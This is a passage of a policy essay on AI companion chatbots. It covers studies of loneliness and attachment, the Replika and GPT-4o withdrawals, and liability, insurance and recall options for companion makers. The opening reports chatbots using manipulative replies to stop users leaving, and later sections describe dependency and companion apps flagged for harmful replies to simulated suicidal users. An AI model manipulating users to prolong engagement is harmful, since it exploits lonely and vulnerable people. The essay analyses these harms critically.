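All five tactics kept people talking, but out of curiosity after the hint and often out of anger after the others, rather than enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people replied politely, with some reassuring the chatbot. A company would therefore be wrong to count this extra time as a sign of satisfaction.

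The participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and the most effective tactic, the hint, gained about 80 seconds. Nobody has shown that such replies keep customers for months. The more forceful replies also damage the company's reputation, but the hint does not.

### Comfort in the short term

The best argument against making companions colder is that they can comfort lonely people. De Freitas also co-wrote the best-known evidence for this, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot group's average loneliness score fell from 33.5 to 26.8, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations. Talking to a person had almost the same effect, at 0.24. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

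That experiment was small. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of a confusing comprehension question, which left only 54 in the chatbot group. The results held when they included the excluded people. But they measured loneliness immediately after the conversation, when any pleasant distraction would look most effective.

The same project included a week-long study in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that the companion brought temporary relief here too, apparently because people felt heard. About 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the group that only answered surveys. The review also describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than students without one.

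A University of British Columbia trial was less favourable. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a person and about 2% in the chatbot group, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

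The comparison may have favoured the human partners. According to the review, the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. New students also have an unusual need for friends nearby, and a texting partner might become one. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley gave a different explanation, telling Fortune (2026) that a conversation with a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because it lacks the sense of being known by another person.

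The two sets of results are compatible. Talking to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes seems better than sitting alone, but talking to one over two weeks seems worse than getting to know another person. Whether a colder chatbot would help a lonely person therefore depends on what that person would do instead. A student surrounded by other students has better options than a housebound widower at night.

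### Does warmth cause harm?

The first large trial on this question came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

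The engaging voice and the personal topics did not have the worst results, which suggests that intimacy is not simply harmful. At equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice ended up less emotionally dependent than those using text (a coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5) and slightly less lonely. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but less dependent (−0.06).

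The effects are small, and adjusting for usage time may make the engaging voice look safer than it was. People with that voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and heavier users fared worse. The voice's advantages also faded with longer daily use. Loneliness fell a little across the whole trial, but every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the drop. Four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI.

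*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that tested warmth much more directly. The researchers found a direction v in the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 that corresponds to "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user's life. They then changed the activations h to h + λv. A positive λ made the model warmer and a negative λ made it colder, so they could control how warm it was by changing λ.

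They made five versions, with λ from −1 to 1, and randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to one of them. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
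| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

This is good evidence that warmth causes attachment. Attachment peaked at a λ of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, fairly close to the peak. A company that made such a model moderately cooler could therefore expect less attachment.

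A company might not lose much by making its chatbot less intimate. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as people tired of the warmth and came to like the cooler models. A company that relies on first impressions will overestimate how much its customers value warmth.

Yet people with the cold versions were no better off. Their emotional health differed from that of people with the warm versions by 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05), and the difference in social health was not significant. Warm versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Participants assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended with marginally worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics.

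The clearest warning is that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimated that one extra person would develop it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. For warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones, the estimate was one for every 11. The pattern is not a medical diagnosis, and the participants who showed it may have been well.

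The trial also could not measure the rare, severe harms behind the lawsuits. At the rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, a group of 2,028 people would include about three who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so even a large change in their risk would barely alter the group's average.

### Time limits and memory

The case for breaks and time limits rests on correlations. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the analysis adjusted for how they had started. But Fang and colleagues did not assign people different amounts of time, so some people might have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly.

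Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Character.AI's active users spent about two hours a day on the app, so trials like this one provide little evidence about the users regulators worry about most.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those with higher use at the follow-up had lower wellbeing. Time with other people mainly explained this link. Each standard deviation of more intense use was associated with 0.17 less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of more contact was associated with about 0.15 higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of only about 0.02.

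That result could mean that chatbots displace human company, or that people who had lost touch with friends then turned to chatbots. The researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, and their experience may have been better or worse than that of the people who did.

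None of these studies tested a break reminder or a daily limit. A limit looks sensible for very heavy users, but it is unproven. A company could easily test one by capping a random half of its willing adult users at one hour a day, then asking both groups about their friendships, sleep and mood some months later.

The evidence on memory is better, and suggests that deleting it would achieve little. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the model could draw on a participant's earlier chats. People noticed the difference, but it mostly had no effect on attachment or wellbeing, though memory made the chatbot seem about three points more like a friend. Memory might matter more after a year than after a month, and there are other reasons to limit it, such as privacy and its possible effect on sycophancy.

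### Replika removes erotic role-play

Luka removed erotic role-play worldwide in early February 2023, after the Italian order. Companions that had joined in sexual conversations began to reply "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that customers did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

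The researchers measured the reaction in 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. The negative share of daily posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. It did not rise after a different Replika update that June, so the reaction went beyond the usual complaints about new software.

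This is unusually good evidence that a company's decision upset its users, but it has limits. Software classified the emotions, and people who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than the average customer. Because a sad or angry post isn't a psychiatric diagnosis, we also can't tell from the posts how many people became ill or for how long.

Surveys by the same team help explain the strength of feeling. In one, 101 Replika users rated their companion as closer than a close friend, though not as close as a close family member. In another, 120 users expected to mourn losing Replika more than losing a favourite brand (64 against 47 on a 100-point scale) but less than losing a pet (75). The researchers recruited both groups from Replika communities, so the results describe devoted users.

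De Freitas and colleagues argue that users grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. If so, removing other kinds of warmth could have a similar effect. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year. Although this person knew the chatbot was not human, they felt rejected and manipulated when an update made it more distant, and they stopped using it. The update may have been a safety measure working as intended.

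On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companion, but did not offer new customers the choice. This allowed existing users to resume their relationships without creating new erotic ones, but it came only after seven weeks of distress for users.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep the old model. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision.

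In *Retiring GPT-4o*, OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It had also added a "Friendly" style and warmth controls to newer models in response to people who missed GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits over GPT-4o in the announcement, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision to retire the model.

The 0.1% figure makes the affected group sound smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated the group at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage referred to ChatGPT's weekly users, the number would be closer to 900,000. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so its share among them must also have been higher than 0.1%.

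Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the time GPT-4o was retired in February 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. Wu used a smaller version of GPT-4o to sort the posts, and a post could have two reasons.

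Attachment was a major reason for the protest but not the only one. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an earlier study of the August removal, found that 402 of 1,482 posts expressed a personal attachment to the model. A warmer successor would not have helped other users, who complained that they had spent months building their work around the model and lost it without notice.

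Some users plainly felt serious grief. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote of crying all morning after losing "a friend of my heart". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". The distress is well documented, but these studies collected what people wrote and did not measure anyone's mental health before and after the retirement, so its extent and duration are unknown. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy users might be fine, while very attached ones could grieve as they would for a friend.

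OpenAI's tone made the loss of GPT-4o harder. At the GPT-5 launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. This must have seemed cruel to people who regarded the model as a companion, though it could have been a harmless joke about software. An employee also disparaged the model and its supporters online.

The protest supports an argument for withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, a developer that always gives in to protests could never retire an unsafe model that people love. But users can also be right that a product helped them, and the strength of a protest does not show which explanation is correct.

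Withdrawing a model can also push people towards less protected alternatives. Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for software developers, where the model remained available. A home-made companion like this would lack ChatGPT's crisis notices and alerts unless its owner built them.

### What gradual withdrawal might look like

A company whose users are attached to its model has no painless option. If it keeps the model warm, some users may become dependent, and a family may later blame the model for a death. Making the model colder or removing it may do the most harm to the people the company meant to protect.

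Whether a sudden or a gradual ending is better depends on how dangerous the model is. A gradual ending does less harm if it prevents more serious crises than the model causes during the extra weeks of use. For example, if a gradual ending would prevent 50 crises that a sudden one would cause, and the model causes five a week, the company should take less than ten weeks. These figures are invented, and no company has published real ones. A model that helps people plan self-harm needs an immediate fix, but a company can take longer to change one that is merely too affectionate.

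The most detailed guidance comes from *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a close reading of about 800 posts on losing or leaving a companion, drawn from five Reddit communities. People who believed the loss was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it, moving old conversations to new apps and losing the companion again. One described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who had chosen to leave tended to find more closure.

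That difference may partly reflect who chooses to leave, since people who are ready to end a relationship usually cope better. The paper's summary table also lists repeated attempts to fix things among people who left by choice. Still, it makes sense to tell users clearly what is ending and when. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 probably made this harder, because users learned that protesting could bring GPT-4o back.

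A careful company could begin by closing the old model to new users, as Luka did with erotic role-play, so that nobody else becomes attached. It could then announce a firm retirement date some months ahead and explain the reason. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in January, although GPT-4o's future had been uncertain since August. During the notice period, users could save their conversations, try the replacement and choose their own last day. The company could also lower a daily time limit in steps, as Character.AI briefly did before it closed open-ended chats to minors.

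A company retiring a companion should probably avoid making it colder in the final weeks. A kind farewell without pleading may be safer than a month of growing indifference. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end, even though it took extra time. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

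The farewell could also point people towards human company. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed a cloud-shaped companion with a limited life from the start. When the user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship and lists what the user has learned. The team made these designs to prompt discussion, not as tested treatments. A company that charges a subscription would also lose a customer each time the design succeeded.

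Knox and colleagues suggest giving the companion a happier ending. They point to some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, which could find a partner and leave instead of dying. This might comfort a child, but it would give an adult who half believes that the companion is conscious one more false claim about its feelings. The cloud design avoids this problem by acknowledging that the relationship mattered to the user while stating that the companion was not real.

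Companies can limit attachment much more easily before a product has users. A new companion chatbot that never claims to love anyone may attract fewer customers, but they won't grieve the loss of affection it never expressed.

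## Does the risk keep out the right companies?

Legal risk does not reliably keep out the least careful companies, because a company can lose only what it owns. A rich company may avoid a product that a start-up would sell with fewer safeguards. The companion market partly fits this pattern. In 2025 it had 337 apps that earned money, though most earned very little, and a Chinese company owns one of the most popular. But xAI and Meta entered despite their wealth, and the market may be too small to attract other large companies. Compulsory insurance or a power to recall dangerous chatbots could restrain poor companies better than lawsuits do, though both have serious drawbacks.

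### One product, two decisions

A company that cares only about money will launch a product if the expected profit exceeds the expected loss. Let π be the yearly profit before any losses from harmful messages, p the chance of a disaster each year, L the full cost of that disaster (including damages, penalties and lost business), and A the company's assets. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is p times the smaller of L and A, and it will launch if π > p × min(L, A).

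In this illustrative example, a companion earns $40 million a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $5 billion loss:

| | Rich company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Yearly profit before losses | $40 million | $40 million |
| Most it can lose | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected result | −$60 million | +$39 million |
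| Decision | Stays out | Enters |

The start-up's product is just as dangerous. If the whole $5 billion is harm to users and their families, the expected harm is still $100 million a year, but the start-up expects to pay only $1 million of it. The victims bear the other $99 million. Any company with assets below $2 billion would make the same choice as the start-up, because 2% of $2 billion is $40 million.

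The rich company may still be wrong to stay out. Part of its $5 billion loss might be lost sales of other products after a scandal, which would not injure anyone. If only $1 billion were harm to users, the expected harm would be $20 million a year, half the product's profit. The company would then be avoiding a product that might do more good than harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because they lose everything either way. They may therefore take up activities too dangerous to be worthwhile, and take too little care while doing them.

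In Shavell's model, care that costs x reduces the chance of an accident to p(x), and an accident causes a loss of L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a company that is indifferent to risk and has assets A below L instead minimises x + p(x)A, so it takes less care.

Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of disaster in the example from 2% to 0.5%. The rich company's expected loss would fall from $100 million to $25 million, so it could enter the market and expect to make $10 million a year. The start-up's expected loss would fall by only $750,000, so it would not buy the safeguard.

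The type of liability also matters. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so adequate safeguards eliminate its expected liability. The start-up would refuse an $800,000 safeguard under strict liability, where the safeguard would save it $750,000, but buy it under negligence, where the saving would be $1 million. Shavell therefore concluded that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. But a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that it is less severe under strict liability when care costs money, as hiring engineers and reviewers does. So it is unclear which rule would make a companion company with few assets more careful.

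The model also leaves out things that might restrain a start-up. The founders may care about their users or their own reputations, and they may fear being sued personally, as Character.AI's founders were by Kentucky.

### Who sells companions

The companion market has a few successful apps and many tiny ones. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) cites a count by the research firm Appfigures of 337 companion apps with revenue in 2025, including 128 launched that year. The top 10% earned 89% of the revenue. If the year's total was $120 million, as expected at the time, the other 300 or so apps averaged about $44,000 each. A company that earns so little could hardly pay its own lawyers in a wrongful-death case, let alone compensate a family.

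The market has grown since then but is still small by the standards of the largest AI companies. In *State of AI Apps 2026*, an analysis for the data firm Sensor Tower, Ma (2026) describes companion revenue as spread across many emerging companies with no settled leader. ChatGPT earned nearly $1.3 billion from mobile users in a single quarter, almost nine times the $150 million that all companion apps earned in the first quarter of 2026. These figures exclude payments made through websites.

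No good public count of companion apps by country exists, but several popular ones come from Asia. Talkie had 11 million monthly users in November 2026 (Sorace, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, 2026), close to Character.AI's 12 million. The Chinese company MiniMax runs Talkie through a Singapore subsidiary, SUBSUP (Prokerala, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026).

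Being based abroad can protect a company from paying damages, much as having few assets can. An American family that wins a judgment may still have to ask a foreign court to enforce it, and a subsidiary may own much less than its parent. But companies set up foreign subsidiaries for many ordinary reasons, and there is no evidence that MiniMax did so to avoid lawsuits.

Zeta, a character-chat app from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, shows that a companion can make money. *한 달 40시간 푹 빠졌다”… 챗GPT 누르고 네이버웹툰 턱밑까지 온 ‘제타’* (Edaily, July 2026) calls it a leading example of a profitable generative AI service and puts use at 40 hours a month. *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (이, 2026) reports that it averaged 1.29 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, the most of any such service in South Korea.

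Erotic apps are harder to track. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Character.AI, ranks the most popular consumer AI products, but from October 2026 its list excludes those designed mainly for sexual use. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) warns readers not to take the exclusion as a sign of falling demand.

### The role of open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A start-up that uses one avoids the enormous cost of training its own model. It also does not depend on a supplier such as Anthropic or Google, which forbids erotic use and could cut the start-up off for breaking its rules. Open-weight models therefore make it easier for a company with few assets to sell an intimate product.

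Most companion apps do not say which model they use, so it is unclear how many rely on openly released models. Character.AI, the best-documented case, switched to adapting such models after its founders left. A survey of the models behind the hundred most popular companion apps would help test this explanation and decide whether rules aimed at model suppliers could work.

### Does the market fit the prediction?

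The large number of small sellers fits Shavell's theory, and so do the results of the mid-2026 tests with simulated suicidal users. Companion apps received about three times as many flags for harmful behaviour as general assistants, which we would expect if poorer companies had less reason to pay for safeguards.

But several facts don't fit this argument. Meta and xAI entered the market even though they had plenty to lose, and Grok scored almost as badly in those tests as the companion apps. MiniMax is much more substantial than the start-up in the example. Legal risk has not driven rich companies out of emotional conversation, even if it has discouraged some of them from selling romance and sex.

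The small size of the market is a good alternative explanation for why large companies stay out and small ones enter. Large companies often ignore markets worth a few hundred million dollars a year, whatever the legal risk, and new markets usually attract many small firms. A researcher could separate the two explanations by studying how companies respond when a state increases damages for harmful messages. If Shavell's theory explains the pattern, rich companies should withdraw features or add safeguards in that state, while poor ones should change little.

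### The case for liability

A company knows far more about its chatbot than any legislator does, because it can see which conversations go wrong and test which fixes work. If it has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to find the cheapest effective safeguards, including ones that no law mentions. Courts can also adapt liability to new products faster than legislators can update a detailed statute, because a court can judge whether a design was reasonable even if nobody had thought of that design when the law passed.

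Liability also compensates the people who were hurt. A bereaved family gets no money from a disclosure rule, and a state usually keeps the penalties it wins. Families can sometimes settle without a trial, as Character.AI's settlements show.

In Brookings' panel discussion *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke predicted that suing AI companion companies successfully would be "really hard". The companies state in disclaimers that their chatbots do not provide medical or psychological services, which lets them blame users for relying on the chatbots. Gerke suggested that the law might instead treat a chatbot company somewhat like a doctor, with a duty to put the user's interests first.

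Even a strong legal claim recovers little from a company with few assets. If the start-up in the example caused the full $5 billion of harm, its victims would recover at most 1% of that. Liability therefore works best against companies like OpenAI and Google, which can pay for both damages and safeguards.

### Where the users go

If a careful company closes its companion, some of its users will look for another one. If a share d of them move to an app that is r times as harmful, total harm rises when d × r is greater than 1. Nobody has shown that real harm follows the three-to-one ratio in the tests with simulated users. If it did, closing a typical general assistant to companion users would increase harm when more than a third of them switched to a companion app.

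At the Brookings event, the law professor Gaia Bernstein said that users move to another platform once they notice guardrails, and that a company that makes its chatbot less human-like or less flattering will lose users to its competitors. This is plausible, but she gave no figures. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots points partly the other way, because people's preference for the warm versions shrank over the month. Character.AI's closure to minors was a good chance to measure switching, but there is no public data on how many of those teenagers moved to other companions, or which companions they chose.

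When a company withdraws a companion, users who do not switch to another lose whatever benefit it gave them. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) cites a study of students who used Replika, in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, so they cannot show what would have happened without the app. But if even some are accurate, withdrawing a companion could lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

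Liability largely leaves out the people a companion helps. In an invented example, a companion that prevented ten deaths and caused two would save eight lives overall, but its maker could face two lawsuits and would receive no payment for the ten people it helped. A cautious company might shut it down. No study comes close to measuring the real numbers.

Drug companies face the same imbalance. They pay for injuries without collecting a reward for each life saved, yet they still sell medicines because patients pay for the expected benefit. Companion companies also have one more reason to run a good trial, since they could use the results in court to argue that their design's benefits outweighed the risks.

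Lonely adults could lose the most if companies stop offering AI companions. The evidence of benefit is also most uncertain for them, since the comfort of a short conversation may not last. A rule that pushed companies to make companions safer would serve lonely adults better than one that made every reputable company stop offering them.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Compulsory liability insurance would address the judgment-proof problem most directly. A company with few assets has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. Shavell pointed out that if the person with $30,000 insured against $100,000 of liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. For the start-up in the example, the share is 99%.

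If the law required full insurance and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the start-up's premium would be $100 million a year without the $5 million safeguard and $25 million with it. The start-up would lose $60 million a year without the safeguard and make $10 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard, as the rich company would.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken it when they cannot. A fully insured company whose premium stays the same however careful it is has no financial reason to prevent harm.

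Insurers could partly assess a chatbot's safety by running simulated conversations with it, as researchers already do. But companies change the models behind companion apps without notice, so a January test might be a poor guide to the product in June. Insurers also have few past claims to estimate the chance of a disaster from, and some now exclude generative AI from their ordinary policies. If no insurer would sell the cover, requiring it would amount to a ban.

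Another option is to allow only companies with a minimum level of assets into the market. That would guarantee some compensation, but it would also exclude careful start-ups. Shavell describes a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would keep out owners who could easily pay for the harm they were likely to cause. In the companion market, a similar rule would protect large companies from competition and leave users with fewer choices.

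### Investors and model suppliers

A legislature could also let victims sue the richer companies behind a start-up. Shavell thought this would reduce risk if those companies had assets at stake and could control what the start-up did. The claims against Google in the Garcia case rested on a similar idea.

The main difficulty in holding suppliers liable is that some have little control over how their models are used. A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can monitor an app and cut it off. A developer that publishes an open-weight model usually cannot tell who has downloaded it or supervise every persona built on it. If that developer were liable for every persona, it might stop publishing models, which would also hurt researchers and companies with harmless products. A fairer rule might apply only to suppliers that knew of a specific danger and could have acted on it.

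Most investors have even less control than a supplier. If small shareholders could lose their own savings whenever the company was sued, few would fund a start-up, including one that wanted to build a safer companion. Large investors might still invest but demand a bigger share of the profits. The founders would then have less to lose if the company failed, which could make them less careful.

### Licences

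A licence would let a regulator check a companion before anyone used it. In *Intimacy on Autopilot*, Branch (2025) proposes a narrower scheme that would require independent testing and certification for any companion that claims to improve mental or emotional wellbeing, with agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluating the risks. Such a product could not go on sale without certification, even if its maker had little money to lose.

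A company could avoid Branch's rule by dropping its claims about wellbeing and selling the same chatbot as entertainment. A licence for every companion would be harder to avoid, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as a companion. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services concluded that it makes no sense for policy to separate companions from general chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. A rule limited to companion apps would miss most of the people who confide in chatbots, and reaching them would require licensing general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

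Shavell also notes that safety rules do not make a company pay for the harm it still causes after complying. A licensed start-up could still sell a product whose remaining risks outweigh its benefits.

### Recalls

Bernstein proposes that regulators approve AI companions before launch and have the power to recall those already on sale. She wants regulators to treat companions as a public-health problem and judge them by their effects, regardless of what their makers intended. A company would have to show that a new companion had working guardrails, did not encourage excessive use and did not displace human relationships. She considers recall the most urgent step because many companions are already available.

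Most recalls of drugs, medical devices and cars are voluntary, but companies issue them partly because they know a regulator could order them. Bernstein argues that the same threat would set a minimum standard for every companion, so a careful company would no longer lose customers to less careful rivals. It would also work against a judgment-proof company, since a regulator can take a product off the market even if the company can't pay damages.

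She adds that some proposed bans for minors, including the GUARD Act, already work like recalls. They remove only chatbots that simulate human relationships, and a company could in principle bring back a redesigned product. She does not count laws that let children use companions with a parent's consent, because some children would keep access.

The technology-policy think tank ITIF argues in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) that a ban would cut young people off from support that a safe companion could offer at any hour. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), it prefers parental controls because families and children differ. Bernstein replies that children routinely get around such controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them.

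Her standard of proof may be a bigger problem. Showing that a companion does not displace human relationships could take a year or more, and its maker might replace the model several times in that time. A regulator would have to decide which updates needed a new trial. A sudden recall could also distress attached users, as Replika's change did, so any recall would need a withdrawal plan. A recall limited to minors would not protect vulnerable adults.

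Apple removed MiniMax's Talkie from its App Store worldwide in November 2026 after journalists asked about sexual and abusive conversations that parents had found on their children's accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that Talkie's companions often have romantic undertones. The removal was close to a private recall, and Apple could do it without proving that Talkie had injured anyone and regardless of where MiniMax kept its money.

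Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating for companions offering romantic or sexual interaction, with declarations due by January 2027. The rating alone may do little to keep children out, since Talkie already had one and thousands of children had reportedly used it.

PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai also disappeared from Apple's store in October, and Zeta followed in early November. 이 found no confirmation that Apple had removed them for breaking its rules. People who already had Zeta could keep using it, and new users could go to its website. Talkie was still on Google's store two days before reports spread that it had been removed from Apple's. So an app-store ban can cut off many new users, but determined ones can still find other ways to reach the product.

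Scatter Lab made changes without a reported lawsuit. Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026) reports that, after a controversy over sexual conversations involving underage characters, the company announced plans to limit users aged 19 and under to three hours of use a day and spending of 100,000 won a month. In November it created a safety team under its chief executive, according to Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026). By then, two parliamentary committees had called him as a witness, and he had missed both hearings, citing a trip abroad. Bad publicity, pressure from lawmakers and the loss of access to Apple's store may all have contributed, and it is hard to tell which mattered most.

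### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would protect a company from some lawsuits if it followed approved safety rules. The aim would be to draw careful, rich companies into the market and give users a better alternative to the smallest apps. In the original example, a legal cap of $1 billion on the rich company's loss would cut its expected yearly loss from $100 million to $20 million, and the company would enter the market.

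The cap would not make the product safer. If the full $5 billion were harm to users, they would now bear $80 million of the expected harm each year. A safe harbour is therefore worth having only if the required safeguards prevent enough harm, or enough users leave more dangerous apps, to outweigh the compensation victims lose. A safe harbour would also have little effect on a judgment-proof start-up, which has almost no liability to escape and would follow the rules only if they cost very little.
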